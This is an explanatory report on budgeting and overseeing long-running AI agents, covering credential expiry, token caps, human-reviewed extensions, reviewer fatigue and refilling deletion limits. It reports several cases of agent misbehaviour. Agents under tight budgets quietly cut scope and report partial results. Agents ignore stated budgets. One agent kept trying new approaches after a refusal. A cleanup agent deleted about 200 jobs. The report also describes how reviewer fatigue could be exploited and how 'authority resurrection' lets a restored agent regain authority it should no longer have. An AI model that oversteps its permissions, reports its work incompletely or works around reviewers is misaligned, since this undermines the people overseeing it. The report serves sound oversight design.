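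Restoring an earlier checkpoint adds another risk, because it resets the agent but doesn't undo what the agent has done outside the sandbox. If the agent sent 500 test invoices after the checkpoint, it will have no record of them once restored and may send them again. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a recovery system called Crab, which prevents such repetition by giving the restored agent the recorded replies to actions it has already completed. The paper also cites work on a related attack, "authority resurrection", in which a restored agent regains authority it should no longer have. A cancelled credential stays cancelled if the service checks it on each use, but a single-use approval could become usable again if the only record of its use was inside the sandbox.

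### Credentials in long runs

Credentials often expire during a long run even if the agent never pauses. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that gives an agent's software a short-lived access credential and a longer-lived one for obtaining replacements. Scalekit's *Announcing CIMD support for MCP Client registration* says access credentials usually last 5 to 60 minutes. It also claims that an agent often keeps running after its credential expires, and that its failed requests go unnoticed until somebody sees that the output is wrong. Scalekit sells credential management software, so it benefits from concern about this problem. But Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* confirms that this kind of failure is possible on Anthropic's own platform, where an invalid credential produces an error but doesn't stop the session, so the agent can keep using up its budget without access to a system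 it needs.

*Your OAuth Tokens Expire Mid-Task* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, describes an agent whose credential fails after forty minutes, at step 27 of 40. The team had written code to renew the credential, but the agent's tool didn't use it. Even if it had, two parallel tool calls could have tried to use the same renewal credential at once and broken the session. The post presents this as a typical failure and doesn't name a company, so it explains how this failure can happen but isn't evidence of how often it does.

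*Claude integration in Xcode 26.4 results in 401 after some time*, a post on Apple's developer forum, gives a more specific report. The user says that after they left Apple's programming environment open for about a day, Claude stopped working and a message said its credential had expired. Restarting the program didn't help, and the user had to log out and back in. That is a minor nuisance for someone at a desk, but an unattended agent would have been stuck until somebody came back.

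Automatic renewal handles ordinary credential expiry. Anthropic's platform renews expired OAuth credentials if the developer has supplied what renewal requires, and it can notify the developer when a renewal fails. If the cause is temporary, such as a network fault, Anthropic recommends waiting and retrying. If the service has withdrawn its consent, the user has to authorise the agent again. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, responds to some rejected credentials by rerunning the script that supplies the key and retrying with the new key.

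Retrying matters more as renewals become more frequent. Suppose, for illustration, that one renewal in a thousand fails. With one-hour credentials, the billing project needs 59 renewals, and the chance that all of them succeed is 0.999⁵⁹, or about 94 percent. With five-minute credentials, it needs 719, and the chance falls to about 49 percent. One retry after each failure would raise that chance above 99.9 percent, provided the retry fails independently of the first attempt. If the service is down for an hour or the user has withdrawn consent, an immediate retry will fail too.

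### A permission that expires halfway through the switch

The worst time for a credential to lapse is in the middle of a change that other people depend on. Suppose the billing agent has reached the production switch and has to move 200,000 customer records. It stops the old billing system from accepting changes, copies the records in 20 batches of 10,000, compares the totals, connects billing to the new database and lets changes resume. Each batch takes five minutes. The agent's key lasts an hour and doesn't renew automatically, and it lapses during the twelfth batch. (All these figures are invented.)

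Eleven batches are now in the new database and at least eight are not. The old system is closed, and the agent no longer has permission to finish the move. It can't reopen the old system either, because that requires the same key. The expiry was meant to limit the damage the agent could do, but it has left the company unable to bill anyone until a person steps in.

The database can treat the twelfth batch as a transaction, which means it saves either all of the records or none. But if the connection broke before the confirmation arrived, the agent doesn't know which happened. Sending the batch again could enter 10,000 customers twice, and each of them might then get two invoices. Zhang and Liu use the same kind of case to show that a sound checkpoint isn't enough, because an uncertain change outside the sandbox can make a retry unacceptable. The usual solution is to number the batches and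 have the database store each number in the same transaction as its records. Whoever resumes the work can then look up which batches were saved.

Leaving the old system open during the copying would keep billing available, but customers could still change their addresses and payment details. If the key lapses on Friday and somebody renews it on Monday, the eleven finished batches will be out of date, and the agent will have to find and copy the weekend's changes before it can continue.

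A spending cap can leave the company in the same position. Under Anthropic's session budget, the agent's files and record would survive, but the old billing system would stay closed because the agent couldn't make the request to reopen it. Before closing the old system, the agent's software should check that both the key and the budget will last through the whole switch, with enough left to undo it. This is a form of reservation. The company can also give an on-call employee a separate credential that can only reopen the old system. That credential can safely outlast the agent's key because it can't read or change customer records.

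## Budgets that are too small for the work

A company could avoid many of these interruptions by giving the project enough money at the start. But it has to choose the amount before anyone knows how the work will go, and the same agent can spend very different amounts on the same task.

### Why costs are hard to predict

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured this variation with eight language models on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each model tried each task four times with the same scaffold. Averaged over the runs, the task that used the most tokens used about seven million more than the task that used the fewest. On a single task, some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others.

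*How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) presented the study for Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and repeated the 30-fold figure, which is an extreme. On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. If the billing project varied as much, a company that based its budget on one earlier run could give the next run half of what it needs, even if nothing went wrong.

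The variation comes partly from wrong turns early in a task, which add text that the agent rereads at every later step. Bai and colleagues found that the expensive runs opened and edited the same files repeatedly. Accuracy rose only a little between a task's cheapest run and its second cheapest, then levelled off. A cap can still do harm, because a run may be expensive due to a difficulty that the cheaper runs happened to avoid, and cutting it off leaves the task unfinished.

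Human judgement is a weak guide to how many tokens an agent will use. Software experts estimated how long each repair would take a person. Of the repairs they expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average repair they expected to take over an hour.

The models were poor at predicting their own spending too. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the code and run the existing tests before it estimated how many tokens the repair would take. The highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates of the text it would write, on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship. All eight models tended to guess too low, especially about the text they would have to read. A worked example in the instructions might have pulled the estimates towards its own figure, but the two models the researchers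 retested without it guessed even lower.

Estimates made during the work also tend to be too low. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs to five models and asked at each step for a range that would contain the remaining cost. On software repairs that the model had eventually completed, the best model's range contained the true figure 44.3 percent of the time and the worst model's 6.5 percent. Across four kinds of task, every model's ranges were more often too low than too high.

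A company that asks the agent for a budget should therefore add a generous margin. A small trial may be more informative. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap probe can help predict what a new coding task will cost. In the billing project, the mapping stage could serve as the trial. After ten hours, the company would know how many programs the agent has to convert, which should make the cost of the remaining 50 hours easier to estimate.

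### A cap at the average and a cap at the 99th percentile

Suppose a company runs 110 projects like the billing one. In 100 of them the agent does what its owner wants, and in ten it misunderstands the job or gets stuck. The figures are invented and show what each project would cost if nobody stopped it.

| Cost in dollars | Sound projects | Faulty projects |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 4 |
| 900 | 25 | 2 |
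| 1,500 | 20 | 2 |
| 2,500 | 10 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 0 |
| 6,500 | 1 | 0 |
| No natural end | 0 | 1 |

The sound projects cost 1,200 dollars on average, but a typical one costs 900, because a few expensive projects raise the average. A hard cap at 1,200 dollars stops 35 of the 100 sound projects and four of the ten faulty ones. If the stopped projects end for good, the company spends 84,500 dollars on sound work and gets 65 finished projects, which is 1,300 dollars per finished project. Without the cap, it would have finished all 100 at an average of 1,200 dollars.

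Of the 100 sound projects, 99 cost 4,000 dollars or less, so a cap at that 99th percentile stops one of them. It also stops one of the ten faulty projects, a loop that would otherwise have run forever, and that alone may justify the cap. But the other nine faulty projects finish well under 4,000 dollars, so the cap doesn't prevent any damage they do. Lowering it to 2,500 dollars would stop four more sound projects and no more faulty ones.

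These numbers are based on the assumption that most faulty projects use about as many resources as sound ones. If faulty projects used far more, a cap could separate them better. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 repairs that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them completed. The gap was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. But an agent that fails to repair a program is not necessarily doing anything dangerous.

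In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested how a token cap affects a small open model's ability to repair programs. They gave the model four runs at each of 136 short programs and told it after every attempt how many tests it had passed. The model succeeded in 73.5 percent of runs with only a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and in 53.5 percent with a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. The cap also reduced the tokens used per successful repair from 13,720 to 1,179.

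The cap greatly reduced the resources used per success here, whereas in the invented company it increased them. The results differ because of how the long runs would have ended. A quarter of the runs without the cap reached the safety ceiling, and these must account for most of the tokens. Nearly all of them failed, so the cap saved tokens mainly by ending hopeless runs. A lower ceiling would have made the saving look smaller. In the invented company, every long run among the sound projects would have succeeded if allowed to continue.

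Nabi and colleagues also varied the size of the cap on a separate set of 18 programs. The model succeeded in 63.0 percent of runs with enough tokens for one attempt, 70.8 percent with enough for two and 82.4 percent with enough for four. A weaker model, which succeeded in 11.1 percent of its runs without a cap, repaired nothing under any of these caps. All of these repairs are far smaller than a 60-hour project, so the percentages are little help in predicting how a particular cap would affect a project of that length.

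### Anthropic's task budgets

A hard cap that the agent can't see stops the work at whatever point it has reached. Operating systems have long treated ordinary programs this way. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes ending a program as "simply an event, never a decision to be weighed". An agent that knows its budget can plan for the end, for example by finishing its current table instead of starting another.

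Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory token budget that the developer sets for a whole task, with a minimum of 20,000 tokens. Anthropic's servers insert a countdown into the conversation that only the model can see. The model uses it to pace the work and finish in an orderly way.

The countdown covers the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answers. It counts each of these once, even though the model processes them again at every later step. Anthropic gives the example of a code security review with a budget of 100,000 tokens.

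| Step | New tokens counted | Tokens remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plans and lists the software the code depends on | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Agent reads the result (2,800), then reasons and starts a search (4,000) | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| Agent reads the search result (1,200) and writes its report (6,000) | 7,200 | 81,000 |

The countdown doesn't count rereading, so it is a poor measure of spending. When Bai and colleagues broke down the bills for Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading stored text was the largest cost in every phase of the work, even at the discounted price. Two tasks could use the same task budget but produce very different bills if one took many more steps. A company that wants to limit the bill also needs a cap in dollars, such as Anthropic's session budget.

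Anthropic calls the task budget a "soft hint, not a hard cap". The model may exceed it to finish an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt. The company running the billing project would want that in the middle of its production switch. A separate setting cuts off any single reply that gets too long, but it doesn't limit the number of replies.

Anthropic also warns about budgets that are clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming. With so few tokens, the model may decline the task, cut its scope drastically or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic advises developers who see unexpected refusals or early stops to raise the budget before they look for other causes. It doesn't report how often these problems occur or how small a budget has to be to cause them.

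For the company, a refusal is probably the least harmful of these responses, because it comes before the agent has spent much and makes the problem obvious. Reduced scope is easier to miss. A billing agent short of tokens might rehearse the production switch with 50 customers instead of all, and report that the invoices matched. The report would be true, but the company might go ahead with the switch without knowing that the agent had skipped the customers with unusual contracts. Anyone who sets a tight advisory budget should ask the agent to list what it left out.

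A bookkeeping mistake can have the same effect as a small budget. If the developer's software resends the whole conversation and also subtracts past usage from the budget, the countdown falls too fast and the model wraps up early. If the software instead replaces old parts of the conversation with a summary, the countdown restarts from the full budget unless the developer supplies the remaining amount, because Anthropic's servers keep no record of what the agent used before the summary.

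Anthropic recommends choosing a budget by running a representative sample of tasks without one, recording what each uses, and starting at the 99th percentile. This suits a company that handles thousands of similar requests, but even a rough estimate of the 99th percentile takes about a hundred comparable tasks. Most companies move their billing system to a new database only once, so the first budget for a long, unusual project like that is bound to be partly a guess.

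### Whether seeing the budget helps

The best evidence for showing agents their budget comes from web research tasks. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study largely from Google, limited how many web searches an agent could run and how many times it could open a page. Its Budget Tracker gives the agent brief advice at the start on how to behave when much or little of the budget remains. After each tool result, it shows the number of calls used and left. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent searching to answer.

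| Agent | Limit for each tool | Correct answers | Searches per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 5.2 cents |
| Without tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 8.0 cents |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 9.9 cents |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 6.8 cents |

With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent did about as well as it did with a limit of 100 and no tracker, while making 40.4 percent fewer searches and costing 31.3 percent less. When both agents had a limit of 10, the one with the tracker answered more questions correctly but also cost more. The tracker seems to have helped partly by getting the agent to use more of its budget. Without it, agents with large budgets often stopped while they still had calls left, because they believed they had found the answer or were stuck.

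Liu and colleagues then built a fuller system, BATS, which uses the remaining budget to decide what to do next. The agent keeps a branching plan that records which lines of search have failed. When the agent proposes an answer, a checking step compares it with each condition in the question. Depending on the result and the remaining budget, the agent accepts the answer, continues along the same line or tries another. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6 percent of the BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 12.6 percent for the ordinary agent.

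By default, BATS keeps making new attempts until the budget runs out, and then another model picks the best answer. When Liu and colleagues made it stop at the first answer that passed the check, it scored 18.7 percent, so about half of the improvement came from using the rest of the budget. This is useful when the company wants the best answer it can get within its budget, but telling an agent about a generous budget may also raise the bill.

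Nabi and colleagues found no benefit from telling their program-repair agent about its budget cap. The agent succeeded in 57.9 percent of runs with a budget notice and 60.7 percent with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, a difference that could be due to chance. A running countdown did no better than a meaningless status line. The irrelevant sentence raised success by 7.2 percentage points compared with no added sentence, so if the researchers had compared the budget notice only with no added sentence, they might have concluded that the notice was helping.

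Liu and colleagues had no such control for the Budget Tracker, which gives advice as well as numbers, so it isn't clear how much of its benefit comes from the numbers. The two settings also differ in ways that could explain the results. An agent can easily count ten searches, but it can't easily predict how many tokens it is about to use. And an agent with enough budget for only two attempts has almost nothing to plan. Neither study tested a project lasting several days, where there is far more to plan.

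A budget that is stated but not enforced is a weak limit. When Nabi and colleagues told the model its budget of 1,532 tokens without enforcing it, the model used 9,281 on average, about six times as much. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), from Apple, likewise found that agents often exceed a stated budget if their training never penalised them for doing so. Training with rewards that depend on the budget taught a single model to adapt its resource use to different budgets, including ones it hadn't been given before. Companies that train models can do this, but a business that only rents one mostly has to rely on instructions and hard caps.

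### Stopping too late and too early

An agent that can see its budget still has to judge whether the task is worth continuing. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could turn a language model's abilities into cheap, reusable tools, with a budget of five million tokens per run. In 21 of the 60 runs, the agent ran out of budget before declaring the work complete. When the researchers repeated those runs with the same stated budget but no enforced stop, some agents did substantially better. Other agents stopped too early, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which often declared the task complete and delivered poor work with plenty of its budget left.

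Lin and colleagues found that models usually recognise failure late. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Their doubts increased sharply only in the last fifth of the run. The researchers calculated that automatically ending each run the first time the model called the task impossible would save between 28 and 64 percent of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

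The calculation leaves out the tokens needed to ask the model for its judgement at every step. A loss of a few points is small on a benchmark, but it could mean abandoning a sound project after 50 hours. A company could use the same signal to pause the project and alert a person, so that a false alarm would delay the project instead of ending it.

### How much capability a tight cap removes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measured success across a much larger range of budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports results for hacking exercises as an 80 percent time horizon, which is like METR's 50 percent horizon but requires success four times out of five. For the most capable models, the estimated horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million.

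Small budgets mainly hurt long tasks. For each of 78 hacking exercises and 211 software tasks, AISI looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens, and found that the tokens needed rose with the time a skilled person would take. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens. If a company sets the same cap for every project, it will hardly affect the short ones but may make the longest ones impossible.

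McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, describe the methods behind much of this work. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five runs per task and limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens. Software shortened the agent's record when it grew too long, and agents could submit answers repeatedly. In the hacking tests, agents learned whether they had succeeded. An agent moving a billing system usually has no reliable signal of success, so extra budget might help it less.

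AISI's figures may also overstate how much a tight cap would shorten the horizon of an agent that knew about it. The institute estimated the shorter horizon by counting only successes that came within 2.5 million tokens. An agent told of that limit at the start might have worked more economically, as the agent with the Budget Tracker did.

A larger budget helps on some tasks more than others. Raising the token limit from one million to ten million improved results on two software benchmarks by about 25 percent, but on a set of medical conversations every model's performance stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra budget helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that in computer security, agents solved more attack exercises as their budgets grew but did not improve meaningfully on a defensive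 benchmark.

Where a larger budget does help, each further gain takes more tokens than the last. In March 2026, AISI reported that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore helps about as much as going from 2.5 million to 5 million, but takes ten times as many extra tokens. Even with a limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about 10 dollars and the most expensive less than 60, so a tight cap on tasks of that size saves little money compared with the work it prevents.

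These smooth curves are averages over many tasks, but a single project can be worth almost nothing until its last step. With a hard cap of $1,000, the billing agent could map the database, convert the programs and complete the rehearsal. The company would still be sending its invoices from the old system after paying for five-sixths of the project.

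## Human-reviewed extensions and the cost of asking

If the billing company can raise the agent's cap when the work runs over, it doesn't have to guess the right amount in advance. An extension request also gives a person a chance to look at the results before the agent spends more money. But the project has to wait for that person, who has to spend time on the request and may approve it without reading it.

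### From request to decision

Suppose the billing agent has a hard cap of $1,000 and instructions to ask for more before it runs out. After running for 42 hours, it has spent $840. It reports to a reviewer that the mapping and code conversion are complete, that eight hours of rehearsal and the ten-hour production switch remain, and that it needs $200 on top of the $160 it has left.

The reviewer should check this report against evidence the agent didn't write, such as the provider's bill and a sample of the rehearsal invoices. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) similarly recommends that the system that issues credentials explain each permission request using facts it holds itself, because a malicious instruction in something the agent has read could shape the agent's explanation.

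The reviewer can then grant the request, trim it or refuse it. Trimming suits work that divides easily, such as code conversion. In this case, granting only 100 of the 200 dollars would pay for half of the production switch, which is worse than no switch at all. If the reviewer refuses, the agent can still finish the rehearsal with the money it has, and the company keeps the converted programs.

Some companies already handle their employees' AI spending this way. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* reports that PMG, an advertising agency, limits staff to $50 a day. Employees who hit the limit more than once may get a larger budget or advice on using a different model. At Brainlabs, another agency, employees who reach their limit review their work with a department head, who moves them to a higher tier if the work is good. Both accounts come from executives describing their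 own policies and include no figures on how often managers refuse.

### Waiting for a reviewer

Suppose reviewers work from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays while the agent works around the clock. Each 168-hour week has four 16-hour nights and one 64-hour weekend without a reviewer. A request that arrives during a gap of g hours waits g/2 hours on average, and the chance of arriving in that gap is g/168. The average wait for a request made at a random hour is therefore (4 × 16² + 64²) / (2 × 168), or 15.2 hours. Four requests would add about 61 hours to the 60-hour billing project.

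Weekends account for four-fifths of this average, and half of all requests would wait less than nine hours. The table shows how the delay changes if reviewers also work at weekends, or if the agent asks with eight hours of budget left.

| Reviewers present 9:00 to 17:00 | When the agent asks | Average time stopped | Four requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | At the cap | 15.2 hours | 61 hours |
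| Weekdays | 8 running hours before the cap | 10.1 hours | 40 hours |
| Every day | At the cap | 5.3 hours | 21 hours |
| Every day | 8 running hours before the cap | 1.3 hours | 5 hours |

In a real project, requests for extensions come at predictable times. If the company approves the billing project in five slices of 12 hours and the agent starts at 9:00 on Monday, each of the first four slices runs out at 21:00 and the agent waits 12 hours for review, for a total of 48 hours. If it starts on Tuesday, the fourth wait spans the weekend and the total doubles to 96 hours. The company can avoid much of this waiting by sizing the slices so that they run out during office hours. How often it should review a project also depends on other factors, including how fast a faulty agent can do damage.

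*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of agents that each lack a piece of information. An agent can search for the information, ask a person who is only sometimes available, or do other work that doesn't depend on it. The paper proves that having other work can make it better to ask immediately, because the person can answer while the agent works. In one of its examples, adding one unit of other work raises the probability from 50 to 75 percent that the person has to answer. Asking early therefore saves time on the project partly because it takes more of the reviewer's time. An agent that has already reached a hard cap can't work while it waits, because it has no budget left.

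Delays also grow when several agents share a reviewer. If two projects are stuck and only the reviewer can release them, the reviewer should handle the more urgent one first while the other waits. Wang and colleagues call the loss from that wait the "pairwise price of shared attention". For a reviewer who is available half the time, it equals two periods of delay for the less urgent project. Ten stuck projects form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the number of projects roughly quadruples the total delay from sharing.

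On 864 simulated sets of tasks, a method that takes these prices into account cost 18 to 31 percent less on average than three common rules for deciding when to ask. But Wang and colleagues assume the person always answers correctly, and real reviewers often don't.

### The work of asking and answering

Each request also takes the agent's and the reviewer's time. Suppose the billing agent spends half an hour preparing its report, at a cost of 10 dollars, and a reviewer paid 80 dollars an hour spends 45 minutes checking it. Each request then costs 70 dollars, and four requests cost 280 dollars, or 23 percent of the project's 1,200 dollars. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for agents.

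People's requests for research money are better studied. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members for two British research councils. The median applicant spent 15 days on an application, and the median lead applicant spent 25. The time people spent on each application was worth £24,445 on average, about 3 percent of the sum requested. Only 23 percent of applications succeeded, so the total cost was 13 percent of the money awarded. These estimates are rough because only 11 percent of the people surveyed responded.

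Spending longer on a grant application doesn't seem to make it more successful. Von Hippel and von Hippel (2015), in *To Apply or Not to Apply*, surveyed 195 astronomers and psychologists who had applied for American federal money. An average proposal took the lead researcher 116 hours and a co-investigator 55, and the time spent writing was unrelated to whether the proposal won funding. Resubmitting a proposal is not much quicker than writing a new one. *Can't We Do Better?*, a cost-benefit analysis of proposal writing, cites an Australian survey in which a new proposal took 38 days and a resubmitted one 28.

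Grants are an imperfect comparison, partly because applicants compete for a fixed sum and most of them lose. If a company approves nearly every extension, few requests are wasted, and the 3 percent figure is a better guide than the 13 percent. Grant requests are also much larger, averaging about £849,000, compared with the billing agent's 200 dollars. Code review is closer in scale. Bhati (2026) reports in *Beyond Code Generation*, a review of research on software agents, that programmers at Google spend about an hour getting an average change through review.

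More importantly, applicants bear 89 percent of the cost of British grant applications, whereas in the billing example the reviewer's time makes up 86 percent of the cost. A researcher will think hard before spending 25 days on a weak proposal, but an agent can produce a weak request for a few dollars, so the cost of asking does little to deter weak requests.

Eighty percent of applicants also told Pollitt and colleagues that the process advanced or refined their thinking. An agent's report has a comparable benefit because it can also serve as a handover note for a successor.

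### How carefully people review requests

Human review of extensions protects the company only if the reviewer notices when something is wrong. The best current figures come from permission prompts, where a coding agent asks to take a single action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts. Most of the actions are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

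Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to justify making that check the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, the results are poor enough that a company shouldn't assume its own reviewers would catch most bad requests.

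Reviewers may pay more attention to an extension request than to a single command, because extension requests come less often and concern the whole project. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, and a plan resembles an extension request more closely than a single command does. But people often reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure the share of bad plans they catch.

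Asking people less often may not be enough to make them careful. In the study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do freely and what it had to ask about. Compared with participants in the other groups, they saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond the agent's task, but they approved more of those actions. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions the agent carried out under these rules.

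The wording of a request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to "raise the budget by 200 dollars" has the same fault, because the reviewer also needs to know that the money will pay for changes to live customer records.

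Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described problems with refusing requests. One had turned down several, but the agent then tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. Refusing money has a clearer effect, because a hard cap stops every approach at once unless the agent can draw on another budget.

People who frequently approve an agent's requests may still be supervising it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. They may be watching the work itself instead of the approval prompts, which is harder to do when a project runs overnight.

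### Attention as a budget

Every request uses some of a reviewer's limited attention. Bhati treats that attention, along with money and risk, as one of three budgets that restrict how independently an agent can work. A company may have the money for a project and tolerate its risks but have nobody free to check it. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) applies the idea to individual tasks by giving an agent a limited allowance of the user's attention and evaluating how well the agent uses it.

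More review can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to 20 percent. When the reviewer had to check all 125 actions in the test set, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through. When an automated guard sent only the riskiest 64 percent of actions to the reviewer, 42 percent of the dangerous ones got through, even though the guard let some pass without review.

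Turan acknowledges that this result follows from his assumed fatigue curve, which he did not fit to data from real people. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start, so assuming that a fresh reviewer is perfect is much too optimistic. The simulation is more useful for showing how someone could exploit fatigue. If the guard forwards 88 percent of routine actions, 50 harmless requests tire the reviewer enough to give a malicious request a 40 percent chance of approval. Four extension requests for one project are unlikely to exhaust a reviewer, but someone reviewing 20 such projects would face 80 requests.

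*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that reviewers may be losing attention if they spend less time on each decision while their approval rate stays the same, or if they spend no longer on complicated work than on simple work. A company could check for both patterns by recording when a reviewer opens and decides each extension request.

Ten of the invented company's 110 projects were faulty, so if reviewers catch 13.6 percent of faulty projects, one review has about a 1.2 percent chance of stopping one. At 70 dollars, a review pays for itself only if each project it stops would have caused about 5,700 dollars of further losses, or about 1,500 dollars if reviewers catch half. Nine of the ten faulty projects would have cost 2,500 dollars or less from start to finish, so savings on running costs alone would rarely justify an inattentive review. A review just before the production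 switch is much more likely to pay for itself, because a mistake there could corrupt the customer records.

### The soft budget constraint

Even a careful reviewer can have good reason to keep funding a bad project. Suppose the billing project turns out to need 2,400 dollars, and the new database is worth only 1,500 to the company. If the company had known this, it would never have started. But once it has spent 1,200 dollars, it can either stop with nothing or pay another 1,200 for something worth 1,500. Approving the extension is then the better choice, though it still leaves the company 900 dollars worse off than if it had never started.

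If the people who propose projects expect this, a cap gives them little reason to be realistic about costs. The economist János Kornai called such a limit a soft budget constraint. He was describing state-owned firms in socialist economies, which could keep making losses because they expected the state to rescue them. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) surveys the research that grew out of the idea.

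Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, model how the problem arises in lending. Lenders in their model can't tell good projects from bad ones in advance, and may continue to finance a bad project after discovering its quality because the money already spent can't be recovered. If lenders can commit not to refinance, entrepreneurs have less reason to propose bad projects. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that dividing credit among many lenders makes such a commitment possible. A company could try something similar by capping the total its reviewers can approve.

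They also note that decentralised credit puts too much weight on short-term returns. A company that never grants extensions would likewise lose slow but good projects. At the company with 110 projects, 35 of the 100 sound ones needed more than the average cost of 1,200 dollars.

With AI agents, the softness probably comes more from the people involved than from the agent. A manager who wants the billing project approved may ask for $1,200 while expecting it to need $2,000. Parkinson and colleagues describe earlier schemes that gave employees risk budgets for access to sensitive systems. One relied on users to save their budget because spending it quickly made an audit more likely. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that an agent's budget needs enforcement because an agent doesn't fear an audit.

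Refusal can matter even when it is rare. If the prospect of refusal discourages people from making bad requests, most requests will be good and reviewers will approve nearly all of them. A 97 percent approval rate could therefore result from effective deterrence or from careless reviewing. To tell which, the company needs to know how likely reviewers are to refuse a bad request.

Suppose a manager gains G when a reviewer approves an inflated request and loses L when a reviewer refuses it. If reviewers refuse inflated requests with probability q, the manager can expect to lose by inflating a request when q × L is greater than (1 − q) × G. At the 13.6 percent refusal rate that Anthropic's testers achieved, the loss would have to be more than six times the gain, and at 5 percent it would have to be more than 19 times. The company could estimate q by occasionally inserting a bad request of its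 own, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. It could also make refusals more consistent by tying the money to results that a reviewer can check.

### Allowances that refill

A company can reduce the demands on its reviewers by letting agents take small, routine actions without asking, up to a limit that refills over time. In the talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* ("token" here means a credential), Anthropic engineer Malhotra (2026) describes how this works at Anthropic. A cleanup agent there was supposed to delete unneeded computing jobs, but its faulty filter matched everything, and the agent deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting roughly 20 engineers.

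Afterwards, a neighbouring team limited deletions to a fixed number per hour for each type of resource in each area of the system. An agent that stays within the limit needs no approval. Once the agent reaches the limit, the system rejects further deletions until the allowance refills. A person can bypass the limit, but the bypass doesn't work inside an agent's session. Malhotra estimates that the limit would have stopped the faulty agent after a few tens of deletions. A separate program attaches the agent's identity to every request, because an agent that could choose its own name could get a new allowance by changing it.

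Malhotra requires human approval only for actions that the agent can't undo or that could do unacceptable damage. He also distinguishes mistakes that people will notice from those they won't. An agent at Anthropic may switch a software test back on, because a wrong decision causes a visible failure, but only a person may switch one off, because that could hide a real fault. Malhotra is an engineer describing his employer's practice, and he doesn't report measurements of how many approvals the allowances saved.

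A refilling allowance limits the rate of damage but not the total. At 30 deletions an hour, an agent could still delete 1,920 jobs over a 64-hour weekend. Malhotra's team therefore also uses alarms that alert a person when an agent's combined activity looks unusual.

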